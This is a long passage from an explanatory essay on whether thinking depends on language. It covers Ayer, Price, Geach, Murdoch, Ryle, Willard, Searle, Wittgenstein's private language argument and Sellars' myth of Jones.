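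This avoids the circularity of dictionary definitions, but Ayer still needs to explain what a person does when she relates a word to a situation. To use "ice" properly at the edge of a pond, Tom has to be able to tell ice from water. If he can do that without symbols, and if doing it counts as thinking, then using symbols depends on thinking that doesn't use them.

Ayer returned to the topic of the lecture in 1958, in an essay on meaning and intentionality (the way thoughts and words are about things), which Quinton says reached no very definite conclusion. He never had the lecture reprinted, either in his own collections of essays or in an anthology. Quinton suggests that he may have become dissatisfied with its doctrine, but this is a guess.

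### Price on recognition without words

Two Oxford philosophers, H. H. Price and J. D. Mabbott, published article-length discussions of the lecture soon after it appeared, which was unusual for an inaugural. Price then set out an alternative in a long book, *Thinking and Experience* (1953). Price (1959), in *Comment on "Price's Theory of the Concept"*, wrote that one of his main aims had been to protest against a "linguistic epistemology", a theory of knowledge built around language. He thought the logical positivists had begun the move towards it and Wittgenstein and his followers had completed it. He had written so much about animals, signs and mental images because he wanted to oppose that move.

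Price agreed with Ayer that words must be connected to observable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* quotes his remark that for an empiricist "it all comes down to ostensive definition in the end", meaning that we eventually have to explain words by examples rather than by more words. But Price also thought that having a concept means being able to recognise the things it applies to, and that both animals and people can do this.

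In *Critical Notes*, a review of the book in the journal *Mind*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1954) summarises Price's account of how a child learns a basic word such as "snow". The people around her must use the word regularly in the presence of snow, and mostly truthfully, though consistent lying would also work because she could still find the pattern. She usually learns several connected words at once, by trial and error. To notice that the word regularly goes with snow, she must already be able to pick snow out.

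Price argued that we often recognise things where words would be no help. We may recognise a friend by a look we cannot name or even picture. Similarly, the woman might be able to pick out other coats whose shoulders hang like those of her friend's coat, without having a word for the way they hang.

But a case like this refutes Ayer only if recognising something involves having a thought, and Price's own account makes that doubtful. He held that when someone looks at snow and recognises it simply as white, she can't be mistaken, because this sort of recognition is too basic to be true or false. If so, she has not yet had a thought in the sense used here, since a thought can be true or false.

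She may also recognise the snow as cold without touching it. Here she can be wrong, since what looks like snow may be cotton wool in a shop window. Price called this sign-cognition. The whiteness she perceives is for her a sign of the coldness, which she doesn't perceive. He argued that sign-cognition doesn't depend on words or images, and that it resembles thinking in that it can be mistaken, concerns something not present to the senses, and is abstract. A cat, for example, responds in much the same way to mice of different sizes and colours.

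Price found something like logic in a cat's behaviour. A cat that expects a mouse to come out of a hole is in a state we might express as "Not yet". If no mouse comes, the cat is then in a state we might express as "Not after all". When the mouse is in view, the cat is ready to do one thing if it runs left and another if it runs right. This resembles understanding "if" and "or", though the cat has no words for either.

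Broad admired Price's book but doubted some of its arguments. Price insisted that recognition involves memory, yet he allowed that a cat created one second ago, with all the apparent memories of an ordinary cat, could recognise a mouse. Broad objected that "memory" then means little more than a feeling of familiarity, so saying that recognition requires memory is almost a tautology. He also questioned Price's claim that we recognise a thing by its sign only if we have recognised it directly before. We can tell by looking that something is lead, but nobody recognises lead directly, because being lead depends partly on how a substance behaves.

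A defender of Ayer could use the first of these criticisms to argue that when a mouse looks familiar to a cat and the cat crouches, nothing has happened that deserves to be called thinking. That is plausible for bare recognition, but less so for the cat's expectation, which can be wrong and which the cat can give up when nothing appears. The defender could reply that the cat is watching intelligently but not thinking, since it isn't using symbols. Ryle's account of intelligence would allow this, because it applies to many actions that involve no symbols. But if the only reason for denying that the cat thinks is that it has no symbols, the identity thesis has become a decision about how to use the word "thinking".

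Images raise a further difficulty, since someone who pictures a fox terrier may be thinking of that one dog, of dogs in general or of animals. Price asked what makes the difference when the picture could be the same each time. He answered, in part, that it depends on the person's interests and on which further images she is ready to call up. She might go on to picture a spaniel if she is thinking of dogs, or a horse if she is thinking of animals. This is close to Ayer's appeal to dispositions, and it suggests that an image becomes a symbol only through what the person is prepared to do with it.

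### Geach on judging as an event

Ayer's theory relies heavily on dispositions. Tom may say "The ice is thin" to himself when he believes it, or when he is only considering it. If these are not different mental acts, they presumably differ in what Tom is ready to do next, such as keep off the ice or test it with a stick. But what he is ready to do also depends on what he wants, so Ayer's theory may also face the circularity between belief and desire that Chisholm and Geach described in 1957.

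Peter Geach raised another objection, against Ryle, in *Mental Acts*, his book of that year. Ryle had treated many statements about what is going on in someone's mind as wholly or partly statements about what the person would do in various circumstances. Geach replied that when two people would behave differently, we expect some actual difference between them to explain it. He compared a magnetised piece of iron with an unmagnetised one. We could say they differ only in that the first would attract iron filings and the second would not, but a physicist would have no patience with someone who told him to stop there.

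Geach held that there are acts of judgement, which are events, as well as beliefs, which are dispositions. Tom may have believed for years, even while asleep, that ice is thin near the reeds. His judgement that the ice in front of him is thin occurs on a particular afternoon, as he looks at it.

This doesn't refute Ayer outright, because his theory includes an event, Tom's silent use of the words. But Tom could say the same words to himself as a line from a song, without judging anything. According to Ayer, only Tom's dispositions would distinguish the two events. Geach's comparison with iron gives a reason to look for something actual that explains those dispositions. Ayer could answer that it is a state of Tom's brain, and that this state is no more a second act of thinking than the structure of a piece of glass is a second act of being fragile. That seems a fair answer, though it means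 that the words and images that go through Tom's head are only part of what makes him count as judging.

Geach's own account of judgement gave language an important place, since he proposed that we understand judging by analogy with saying, as when the Bible describes the fool who "hath said in his heart, There is no God". But he thought the analogy has limits. A spoken sentence takes a certain time, and its words come in a certain order, whereas Geach argued that it makes no sense to ask how long an act of judging lasts or which of the ideas in it comes first. If he was right, Tom's silent sentence has an order and a duration that his judgement lacks, so by Leibniz's law they are different things. Ayer would have to reply that the judgement seems to have no duration only because "judge" reports the result of an activity that does take time, as "win" reports the result of running a race.

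### Working something out in silence

According to Quinton, Ryle saw that his approach works well for knowing, believing and doubting, but less well for what he called pondering, when someone works a problem out in his head. A person who ponders may sit still for several minutes and do nothing an observer could describe as intelligent or stupid. Julia Tanney writes in her commentary on the 2009 edition of *The Concept of Mind* that Ryle accepted silent episodes such as humming a tune in one's head, but that many readers, and later Ryle himself, thought the book played them down too much. He returned to the subject in a series of papers beginning in the early 1950s. Sibley (1970), in *Ryle and thinking*, notes that in these papers Ryle regularly separates thinking in the sense of "pondering, musing and calculating" from thinking that something is the case.

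Quinton says that pondering was not a problem for Ayer, because Ayer allowed private events. That holds for the cashier's silent sum, where numerals go through her head at every step. Other kinds of pondering involve fewer such events. Someone trying to see what is wrong with an argument may have in mind only a word or two and a vague image of two things that don't fit together, with long gaps when she could report nothing.

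Price described this by saying that thought "overflows symbols". In Broad's summary, Price distinguished between working out a problem for the first time, arranging one's ideas carefully to state them, and going over familiar ideas. People use few symbols for familiar ideas because habit lets them abbreviate. But they also use few when working something out for the first time, which habit can't explain because they have not yet had the whole thought to abbreviate.

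Price gave two more pieces of evidence. People searching for the right word reject several wrong ones before finding one that satisfies them, so something other than the right word must guide their choice. And someone in the middle of a long explanation can keep only a few words in mind at a time, yet what she says next depends on everything she is explaining.

One traditional explanation is that she inspects a pattern of abstract ideas and checks her words against it. Price rejected this because he looked for such a pattern in his own mind and couldn't find it, the same sort of reason Ayer had for rejecting separate mental acts. Price suggested instead that many of her dispositions are partly aroused at once, which gives her a felt readiness to say some things and not others.

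Ayer could accept much of this, since he already used readiness to distinguish the cashier from the boy. But the cashier's readiness is part of how she says a series of numerals. Someone who puzzles over an argument for a minute with almost no words or images uses hardly any symbols, so her readiness can hardly be part of how she uses them. Ayer would have to say either that she was not thinking for most of that minute, or that being ready to use symbols is sometimes enough for thinking.

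## Murdoch's argument that thinking exceeds its words

Price held that thought "overflows symbols". Iris Murdoch, who taught philosophy at Oxford, used the same verb in 1951 when she wrote that "a thought experience overflows its verbal content". Her paper was part of "Thinking and Language", a symposium with A. C. Lloyd and Gilbert Ryle. She proposed to set aside every theory of thinking, including the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, and to begin by describing the activities that people ordinarily call thinking.

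### What Murdoch granted

Murdoch agreed with much of what Ryle had written. Jamieson (2023), in *Paradox and discovery*, reads her paper as a response to his 1949 book, although she never names him. She granted that thinking is sometimes silent speech, and that once someone has worked out what she thinks and found words for it, her thought is "readily exposable". Her listener may have to pay attention to her tone, gestures and circumstances, but he doesn't need access to a further mental item that her words stand for. When the woman tells her husband that her friend's coat is ugly, he knows what she thinks of it.

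Murdoch also granted that we can rightly judge people's intentions from what they do and what we know of their past. She wrote that when we use words for mental states, we look at "context and conduct, not inner events", and she called this "true up to a point". But she disagreed with anyone who takes these cases as the pattern for all thinking, and held that thought and language "are not co-extensive".

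### What someone was thinking and what she said to herself

Suppose a woman has been staring out of a train window, and her son asks what she was thinking. She says she was wondering whether to sell her mother's house, but the only words that had gone through her head were "the stairs". From those words alone, her son would have learned almost nothing. Her answer does tell him what she was thinking, but she composed it for him only after he asked.

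Murdoch argues that the words that occur to people often differ from what they would say they were thinking, and that sometimes no words occur at all. If the woman's thinking had been only her silent words, her son could have learned what she was thinking from a complete record of them.

A follower of Ayer can reply that "the stairs" was an abbreviation, and that it was part of a thought about selling the house because she was ready to go on to ask herself, for example, what the house would sell for. On this view, as in Price's cases of pondering, most of the thought consists of words and images that she could have used but didn't. Or she may have formed no definite thought until her son asked. In that case her answer completed her thinking, and she was mistaken if she took it for a report of an earlier thought.

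Murdoch's example was reading a stanza of John Clare's poem "Summer Images". She described the experience as a "smooth delicate suspense" followed, at the last line, by "an enormous sense of chaotic expansion". Clare's words were part of what she was reflecting on, but she also attended to texture and rhythm, and had to look for her own words to describe them.

This example counts against the identity thesis if attending to the movement of a poem is a kind of thinking, as most people would allow. It does not count against the coextension thesis, because a feeling of suspense, like Schlick's incommunicable experience of green, is neither true nor false. The claim that the stanza produces suspense and then expansion can be true or false, but Murdoch stated that claim in a sentence.

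She thought that such descriptions could be judged by standards of truth, though not by those of scientific verification. Several people can touch a rock and agree that it is smooth, but nobody else can inspect Murdoch's experience of the stanza. She proposed to judge descriptions of experience by their "adequacy, richness, flexibility", which depend on whether the person describes the experience truthfully and imaginatively. Carnap would have said that her sentence then has no content for anyone else. But another reader can go back to the stanza with her phrase in mind and check, at least against his own reading, whether the last line opens out.

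### Why the words may be missing

Murdoch discussed the idea that language is a "coarse net through which experiences slip". She called views of this kind "neurotic or metaphysical". If the idea means that nobody ever manages to say what they think, her own concessions contradict it. Jamieson argues that Murdoch still thought it worth taking seriously, and traces this attitude to John Wisdom, who supervised her at Cambridge in 1947 and 1948. Wisdom held that a philosophical claim can be false and still direct attention to something familiar that people have overlooked. For example, he thought it false that nobody knows what goes on in another person's mind, but the claim reminds us that nobody else can find out that I am in pain by having my pain.

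On Jamieson's reading, someone who says that people "cannot" put their thoughts into words may be making a logical, practical or personal point. The logical point, illustrated by the train window example, is that an episode of thinking need not consist of sentences, so a sentence that reports it need not repeat anything that occurred in it. A better vocabulary would not change this. But this difference between thinking and reporting does not limit what people can report. The woman on the train, for example, told her son exactly what she was wondering.

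Practical obstacles come from the phrases a person has available. Someone who has lain awake over bad news may say the next day that she is in a mental fog. This is true, but it leaves out that her thoughts are slow and that scraps of the news keep interrupting them. Murdoch wrote that a conventional description can "stifle" what is particular in an experience. She also thought that people can overcome this obstacle by inventing a comparison or borrowing one from a poet. The woman who can't say what is wrong with the shoulders of the coat may be in this position, and a tailor might supply the phrase she needs. If she exclaims "That's it!", her exclamation alone doesn't show whether she is recognising what she already thought or adopting his opinion.

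A personal obstacle is one that the thinker helps to keep in place. Murdoch mentioned Count Mosca in Stendhal's *The Charterhouse of Parma*, who dreads hearing the word "love" pass between Fabrice and the Duchess. Mosca knows the word, but he fears what would become clear if they said it. Murdoch also mentioned Gwendolen in George Eliot's *Daniel Deronda*, who hesitates to help her detested husband as he drowns. It matters a great deal to Gwendolen whether she meant him to die. She could try honestly to remember, or she could avoid finding out by telling herself that she panicked, as people expect women to do.

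Murdoch's later essay "The Idea of Perfection" describes someone who overcomes an obstacle like this. As *Experience, Criteria, Action, Art* retells the example, a mother thinks her son has married a "silly vulgar girl". She begins to suspect she is snobbish or jealous, and looks again. In time she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than juvenile. The daughter-in-law may be living abroad, or dead, and need never know of either opinion. The mother had enough words at every stage, but she had to become willing to use different ones.

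So neither the practical nor the personal obstacle is permanent, even if many people never overcome them. Only the logical point always holds, and it leaves open whether there are thoughts that nobody could put into words.

### Ryle's answer

Ryle did not claim that all thinking is talking. He accepted that there are silent episodes of thinking, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he also agreed that sometimes only the person herself can say whether she is pondering, calculating or letting her mind wander. He denied that there is a general answer to what thinking consists of, just as there is none to what working consists of.

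Urmson (1970), in *Polymorphous concepts*, an essay in a volume on Ryle, compares thinking with work. Some work needs tools and some doesn't. An artist's model may be paid to sleep. A policeman on his beat may do nothing, outwardly or inwardly, that he wouldn't do strolling the same streets off duty. "Work" is therefore a polymorphous concept, meaning that no single activity has to occur in every piece of work, though we can still say exactly what each job involves.

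If thinking is like this, the claim that it always consists of using symbols is wrong in the same way as the claim that work always consists of using tools. Ryle therefore agrees with Murdoch against Ayer on this point. But he would deny that the woman on the train and the reader of Clare share some non-verbal ingredient that makes them both thinkers.

The comparison is not entirely convincing. The policeman is working because of his contract and his hours, so nothing inside him has to change when his shift ends. Whether someone is thinking at a given moment doesn't seem to depend on such arrangements. According to the London Review of Books' *Ryle remembered*, Ryle persistently fails in his later essays to make clear why facts about language should support his philosophical conclusions. Even if people apply the word "thinking" to many different activities, those activities might turn out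 to have something in common, as ice and steam turned out to be made of the same thing.

Ryle and Murdoch also disagreed about how a person finds out what she thinks. In his book, Ryle said that she learns this in much the same way as anyone else could, by noticing what she does and what she says when she is not choosing her words. She has more evidence than other people because she is always present. This account works for long-standing opinions but not for Gwendolen, who already knows that she hesitated. Ryle could reply that what she would have done if her husband had been easier to reach is relevant evidence, and it is. But she is asking about a particular moment, and two women who hesitated for equally long might have to give different answers.

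### Willard on thinking without signs

Murdoch argued that thinking is sometimes more than the words that accompany it. The American philosopher Dallas Willard went much further and maintained that nobody ever thinks in language at all. Willard (1973), in *The Absurdity of 'Thinking in Language'*, began with the more modest conclusion that people do not always do so:

1. People use language only when they produce or perceive signs that can affect the senses.
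2. People often think while they are neither producing nor perceiving any such signs.
3. So people often think without using language.

His examples included thinking of Henry VIII, of the Pythagorean theorem and of the first car one owned. A person can think of any of these without its being present or acting on their nerves, and without hearing or seeing any words. People say "A penny for your thoughts" to someone thinking in this way.

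Willard rejected the obvious reply that the thinker is talking to herself silently, comparing silent speech to a silent trumpet solo. He agreed that people, especially academics, often imagine words while they think. But he argued that imagining a word is not using it, just as imagining a horse is not using a horse.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody can ride an imaginary horse, because it can't bear a rider's weight. But a numeral in a sum only has to remind the cashier which number to add next, and an imagined one can do that too. When she does her sum silently, she can carry an imaginary two and reach the right total, so there seems to be no good reason to deny that she is using it. The first premise is therefore too strict. Without it, the argument needs cases in which someone thinks without even imagined words. Willard assumed that these are common, and psychologists have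 since tried to find out whether they are by interrupting people at random moments and asking what was in their minds.

Willard's argument for the stronger conclusion depends on the word "with". Someone who cuts bread with a knife has to do something *to* the knife, such as grip it. Likewise, someone who thinks with words would have to do something to the words, such as produce or alter them. People do this with their mouths and hands, but Willard argued that thinking alone can't do anything to a sign. Writing a sentence involves both thought and language, so on his view it is not simply thinking.

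This assumes that anyone who thinks in language must be using it as an instrument, but a pianist can play in C minor without doing anything to C minor. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had compared thinking while writing to walking gracefully, which involves no second activity besides the walking. Ryle described intelligent action in the same way. Willard answered that people have thoughts without writing or speaking, whereas nobody is graceful without behaving in some way. This is a fair objection to identifying thinking with overt speech, but it doesn't prove that thinking never takes place in words, because some thinking could be attentive speech even if other thinking is not.

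### Words on the tip of the tongue

A more familiar example of thought without the right word is knowing which word you want but being unable to recall it. The American psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill induced this state in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966). They read 56 students the definitions of 49 uncommon words and asked for the word that matched each definition. Students who felt sure they knew a word but could not recall it guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any other words that came to mind.

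The students reported 360 of these states, about one for every eight chances. They guessed the first letter correctly 57 per cent of the time. Of the words they wrote down as similar in sound to the missing word, 48 per cent had the right number of syllables, compared with 20 per cent of those they wrote down as similar in meaning. When the missing word was "sextant", some students thought of "compass" or "protractor", and others of "secant" or "sexton".

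A student who rejects "compass" without having the word "sextant" in mind still knows something about the meaning she wants. So she can have a definite meaning in mind without having the standard word for it. This supports Price's observation that people reject several wrong words before they find one that satisfies them.

But she can still put her thought into words, because she has just heard the missing word's definition and could repeat it. A defender of the identity thesis can suggest that the definition, or fragments of it, keeps running through her head while she searches, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. She also often knows how the missing word begins, so she isn't completely without words. Her difficulty is a practical obstacle, and it usually ends when somebody tells her the word.

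### Whatever can be meant can be said

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the American philosopher John Searle proposed that "whatever can be meant can be said", which he called the principle of expressibility. He held that whenever someone means something, there could be some expression that states it exactly. The principle allows for all these failures to say what one means. A speaker may know too little of a language, or the language may lack the words, but in principle she could learn more of it or add to it.

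He allowed that the right expression may not produce every effect the speaker wants, such as the emotions a poem arouses in its readers, and that other people may be unable to understand it. So Murdoch could describe her experience of the stanza exactly without giving anyone else that experience, and Frege's Dr Lauben could state to himself the thought that only he can grasp.

Although the principle is hard to refute, it doesn't establish the coextension thesis. It covers what people mean when they speak, and someone who is only thinking may not mean anything by any words. To infer that whatever can be thought can be said, Searle would also need the premise that whatever can be thought can be meant. Another question is how much a speaker may add to a language in order to say something. If the woman may declare that "zib" stands for whatever she now thinks about the shoulders of the coat,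 then she can "say" any thought, but her husband won't learn what she thinks, and she may forget what "zib" means by the next day.

Defenders of Searle's principle can also challenge an opponent to produce a thought that nobody could say. If she can tell them which thought she means, she seems to have said it, and if she can't, they have no reason to believe it exists. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made fun of Wittgenstein on similar grounds in 1929 by remarking that what we can't say we can't say, and we can't whistle it either.

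The challenge confuses describing a thought with expressing it. "The first thing Julius Caesar thought on the morning of his death" describes a thought but doesn't express it, since someone can understand the phrase without knowing what Caesar thought or what would have made his thought true. "The ice is thin" expresses a thought, because anyone who understands it knows how things must be for it to be true. So the woman can say without contradiction that she has a thought about the shoulders which she can't put into words, because she is only describing the thought by its subject and by when she had it.

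That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that she has a thought rather than a feeling, and she may not be able to tell which it is.

### More contents than sentences

A mathematical argument seems to avoid this difficulty, because it shows, without giving an example, that there are contents no sentence states. Its first half shows that the sentences of a language are countable, which means that we can number them in a list. Suppose the language is written with 30 characters, including the space and punctuation marks. There are then 30ⁿ strings of length *n*, which is a finite number for each length. We can therefore list the one-character strings in alphabetical order, then the two-character strings, and so on. Every sentence is a finite string, so every sentence has a numbered place on this list.

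Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable. Suppose we have a numbered list of all of them, written as unending decimals. We can construct a number *d* that isn't on the list. If the first decimal digit of the first number is 5, let the first digit of *d* be 4, and otherwise let it be 5. We choose the second digit of *d* in the same way from the second digit of the second number, the third from the third digit of the third number, and so on. Then *d* differs from each number on the list in at least one digit. (Since *d* contains only 4s and 5s, it can't be an alternative way of writing a number on the list, as 0.4999… is an alternative way of writing 0.5.) So the list was incomplete, and the same construction works for any other list.

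For each real number *r* between 0 and 1, there is a proposition that the distance between two given points in space is exactly *r* metres. These propositions are all different, because any one of them could be true while the others are false. So there are uncountably many of them, but only countably many sentences. If each sentence states one proposition, then most of these propositions have no sentence that states them.

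It follows that propositions outnumber the sentences of any one language with a finite alphabet, but not that anybody's thoughts do. A person has only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime. To think that the distance is exactly *r* metres, she would have to distinguish *r* from every number near it. She can do this for ½ or its square root, because a short rule fixes all the digits, but most real numbers have no such rule. And if a person's possible thoughts depend on finite combinations of a finite stock of elements in her mind or brain, then we can list them just as we listed the strings. Perhaps nobody can think the propositions that no sentence states.

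The argument also assumes that a sentence states the same proposition every time it is used. This is false of sentences like "They are that far apart", said by someone holding up her hands, because the proposition stated depends on the distance between her hands. If that distance can vary continuously, this one sentence can state uncountably many propositions on different possible occasions.

The argument also doesn't give an example of something that no possible language could state. Suppose we list all the numbers that the expressions of some language define, and construct *d* from that list. The language has no expression for *d*, but the instructions for constructing *d* define it in a richer language, one that can also describe what the original language's expressions define. The richer language leaves other numbers undefined. So no single language can state every proposition, but each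 proposition may still be statable in some language, which is all the coextension thesis requires.

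## How Wittgenstein, Sellars and Davidson tie thought to public speech

Even if people could state every thought in some language, a thinker might not need to have a language. Under the coextension thesis, a crow could think that a branch is about to break, as long as somebody else could put that thought into words. The dependence thesis rules this out because the crow has no language, but it allows a creature that has one to think without using it.

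Donald Davidson argued directly for the dependence thesis. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his later work, and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued for less direct connections between thought and language. Wittgenstein held that nobody could have a language that only they could understand, and Sellars held that people get their concept of a thought from talking about speech.

### Two kinds of privacy

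Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* was published in 1953, two years after his death. In section 243 he asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations, so that nobody else can understand it. A language is private in this sense only if nobody else could ever learn it, however clever they were and however long they watched the speaker. The shorthand Samuel Pepys used to hide his diary from his household was not a private language in this sense, because later readers deciphered it.

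The encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* makes the same distinction. The argument against private language doesn't apply to someone who uses words that nobody else in fact understands, or who refers to things that only he knows about, as long as others could come to understand or know them in suitable circumstances.

It also doesn't apply to the woman who tells her friend "It suits you". Nobody else knows she thinks the coat is ugly, but she could tell them, even if she dies without ever doing so. If she coined the word "zib" for what is wrong with the shoulders, her husband might still learn the word by noticing which other coats she applied it to. A thought that nobody else *could* know would have to be one that no questions, behaviour or examination of her brain could ever reveal.

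### The sensation diary

Ordinary words for sensations aren't private in the strict sense. A child with toothache cries and holds his jaw, so his mother can teach him what to call the pain. To get a private language, Wittgenstein had to imagine a sensation with no such outward signs. In section 258 he imagines keeping a diary of it, writing "S" on each day he has it.

Suppose the diarist makes her first entry on Monday and another on Thursday. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* reconstructs it, runs roughly like this:

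1. The diarist can't define "S" in words that other people share, because then they could understand it.
2. So she has to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation while she writes "S", as if she were pointing inwardly.
3. This gives "S" a meaning only if it establishes a way of using "S" that later entries can follow or fail to follow.
4. If on Thursday she means by "S" whatever sensation she is having at that moment, her entry can't be false, so it doesn't record a fact.
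5. If she means the sensation she named on Monday, then something must determine which later sensations are the same as that one, apart from her impression on Thursday that this one is.
6. Concentrating and making a mark don't determine this.
7. So whatever seems correct to her is correct, and Wittgenstein concluded that "here we can't talk about 'correct'".

Most of the argument's force comes from step 6, which relies on Wittgenstein's earlier remarks about pointing. If I point at an apple and say a new word, I may be naming the fruit, its colour or its shape. You can tell which only if you already know what sort of word I am introducing. The diarist can't avoid this difficulty by appealing to her knowledge that "S" names a sensation, because "sensation" is an English word she learned from other people, and the private language was supposed not to depend on anything she learned from them.

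She can rely on her memory of giving "S" a meaning on Monday only if she did give it one. Wittgenstein compared appealing to such a memory with buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

He also imagined her discovering that her blood pressure rises whenever she writes "S". She could then use the diary to predict an instrument's reading, and "S" would have a real use. But other people could learn this use too. It would no longer matter whether her sensation was "really" the same each time, because "S" could just mean the sensation she has when her blood pressure goes up.

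### Whether the argument needs a verification premise

For many years most philosophers took the argument to be about the diarist's memory. On this reading, she can't be sure on Thursday that she has remembered Monday's sensation correctly. Nobody can correct her memory the way people can correct memories of public things. Where nobody can correct a mistake, the argument goes, it makes no sense to speak of being right. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in 1964 that this last step revives the verification principle. Without that principle, Thursday's entry may be right or wrong even if nobody will ever know which.

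In *Five Private Language Arguments*, Law (2007) distinguishes five interpretations of section 258 and rejects the argument on all of them. He thinks the most popular one relies on the principle that people can follow a rule only if they have some usable way of checking whether they have applied it correctly, and he denies that principle.

The English philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that the diarist has to remember the meaning of "S", but doesn't also have to make sure that she will never apply it to the wrong sensation in future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even this concedes too much to her, because it assumes that she gave "S" a meaning on Monday and might since have forgotten it. The doubt is whether she gave it a meaning at all, since nobody has yet described anything she did on Monday that would make one later entry correct and another incorrect.

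This version doesn't need a verification premise, because it doesn't infer that there is no fact from our inability to check it. But the diarist's defenders can still say what the fact is. They might suggest that on Monday her brain acquired a tendency to prompt her to write "S" whenever she has a sensation of that kind. On this view, if she has a fever on Thursday and writes "S" for a quite different sensation, she has made a mistake even if she never notices.

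This suggestion has two difficulties. She also tends to write "S" when feverish, so her defenders need a reason to count that tendency as a source of mistakes and not as part of what "S" means. And if the meaning of "S" depends on how her brain works, a scientist who knew enough could discover it, so her language isn't private in the strict sense.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that the first of these difficulties affects every word. Someone who has done only finitely many sums has given answers that fit addition but also fit countless strange rules that agree with addition so far and differ from it later. Kripke asked what makes it true that she means addition by "plus". He took Wittgenstein to answer that no fact about her does, and that we are entitled to say she means addition when her community accepts her answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects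 that Wittgenstein dismissed this paradox as a misunderstanding immediately after stating it. On either reading, a general puzzle about meaning is no reason to think the diarist is worse off than anyone else, unless a community can supply something she lacks.

### Ayer's defence of a private language

A. J. Ayer defended private languages in *Can there be a private language?* (Ayer 1954), his half of a symposium with Rush Rhees, a pupil of Wittgenstein's. Ayer imagined a Robinson Crusoe left on an island as a baby, before he could talk, who grows up alone and invents names for the birds and plants he sees. Ayer saw no reason why Crusoe shouldn't also name his sensations, whether or not a later visitor could learn those names.

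Ayer's main point was that every check comes to an end. Wittgenstein had described someone who tries to confirm his memory of a train's departure by picturing the timetable, and said that this is no real test unless the mental picture can itself be tested. Ayer replied that looking up the actual timetable helps only if I can recognise the figures printed on it. If I ask a friend to look as well, I still have to recognise the words she says. I can finish checking only if I may at some point recognise something without a further check, and Ayer saw no reason why the diarist shouldn't be allowed to recognise her sensation in this way.

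This seems a good reply to the older reading, on which the diarist's trouble is that nobody can correct her. It is less effective against the version that questions what happened on Monday. The figures on the timetable are there whether or not I recognise them, so I can be right or wrong about them. Ayer assumed that the diarist's sensation is similarly of a definite kind, which she can recognise or fail to recognise, but his opponents dispute this.

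Crusoe's names for birds aren't private in the strict sense, since a visitor could learn them by following him around. Wittgenstein therefore didn't need to deny that Crusoe could invent them, although Rhees and some later followers did.

Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks that languages that merely happen to be private are further evidence that the argument of section 258 fails. Such languages are awkward for Wittgenstein because a second diarist might record a familiar ache in a code she never explains to anybody. She would get no more help from other people than the first diarist does, yet her entries would obviously mean something. Wittgenstein's defenders have to say that what matters is the help she could have had. Her ache has causes and effects that other people could trace, and these give her word a use that doesn't depend on her own impression of it.

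As Kenny noted, the argument applies to private mental signs as well as words, so a thinker can't escape it by thinking without language. It might therefore threaten Frege's Dr Lauben, who thinks of himself in a way that nobody else can grasp. What makes this the *same* way of thinking of himself on two different days? If it is only that each time he thinks of himself as the person doing the thinking, then other people can understand this, since they do it too. If there is more to it, Frege didn't say what.

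### The vehicle of thought

In section 329, Wittgenstein says that when he thinks in language, no meanings pass through his mind besides the words, because the language "is itself the vehicle of thought". Ayer had made much the same point when he denied that a separate mental act accompanies intelligent speech. Wittgenstein was describing what happens when he thinks in language, and he didn't say that he always does. So the remark doesn't state the identity thesis, though the phrase about the vehicle sounds like it when taken alone.

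Wittgenstein gives an example of thinking without words. Someone might say, "Yes, this pen is blunt. Oh well, it'll do." Or he might test the point while writing, make a face, and carry on with a gesture of resignation. The gesture can express the thought that the pen will do, even if no words went through his head. His behavior makes sense as an expression of this thought because people have pens, write with them and put up with bad ones.

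Wittgenstein was doubtful about a case that the American psychologist William James had used in 1890 as evidence that people can think without words. Melville Ballard, a deaf man who became a teacher, recalled that he began to ask himself how the world came into being while riding through the country as a boy, two or three years before he started to learn written language.

Wittgenstein wanted to ask Ballard whether he was sure he had correctly translated his wordless thoughts into words. He admitted that the question was strange, since nobody normally asks it. He didn't claim that Ballard's memory had deceived him, but he didn't know what the recollection showed about Ballard's past.

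The question is about more than the reliability of childhood memories. Murdoch's point about reports also applies to the woman on the train, who composed her answer only after her son asked. But if he had asked a minute earlier, she could have told him then. As a boy, Ballard couldn't have spoken or written his question about the world, and it isn't clear what else he could have done that would have distinguished wondering about the world's origin from feeling awe at its size.

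Ballard reported that he had communicated with his parents and brothers by natural signs and pantomime, mostly about everyday household matters. If he had once pointed at the sun and the hills and made the family's sign for building something, his brothers would have had some evidence of what he was wondering. Because he had these signs, his story can't show that a person with no symbols can wonder about the origin of the world. It does count against the view that he needed the words of a natural language, but only if his later sentence describes what he thought at the time, and Wittgenstein asked whether it does.

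### Jones and the silent walker

Wittgenstein's remarks leave it unclear how thoughts can be inner events if people learn to talk about them in public. Sellars tried to explain this in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He was dissatisfied with two accounts that other empiricists had offered. The first treats thoughts as words that people speak or imagine, but people do more thinking than those words can account for. The second treats thoughts as tendencies to behave intelligently, but Sellars suspected that nobody can say which behaviour is intelligent without mentioning thinking.

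His explanation is a story about imaginary ancestors. They speak a language he calls "Rylean", after Gilbert Ryle, in which they describe public objects and how those objects would behave under various conditions. They can also discuss what people's utterances mean and whether they are true. They can make up rough theories that explain what they observe by unseen causes, but they have no words for thoughts.

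A genius named Jones then notices that people behave intelligently even when they aren't talking. One day, for example, Tom says, "The ice is thin," and walks round the pond. The next day he walks round it in silence. Jones proposes that on both days something happened inside Tom that resembled saying "The ice is thin", and that on the first day it ended with Tom saying it aloud. Jones calls these inner episodes thoughts.

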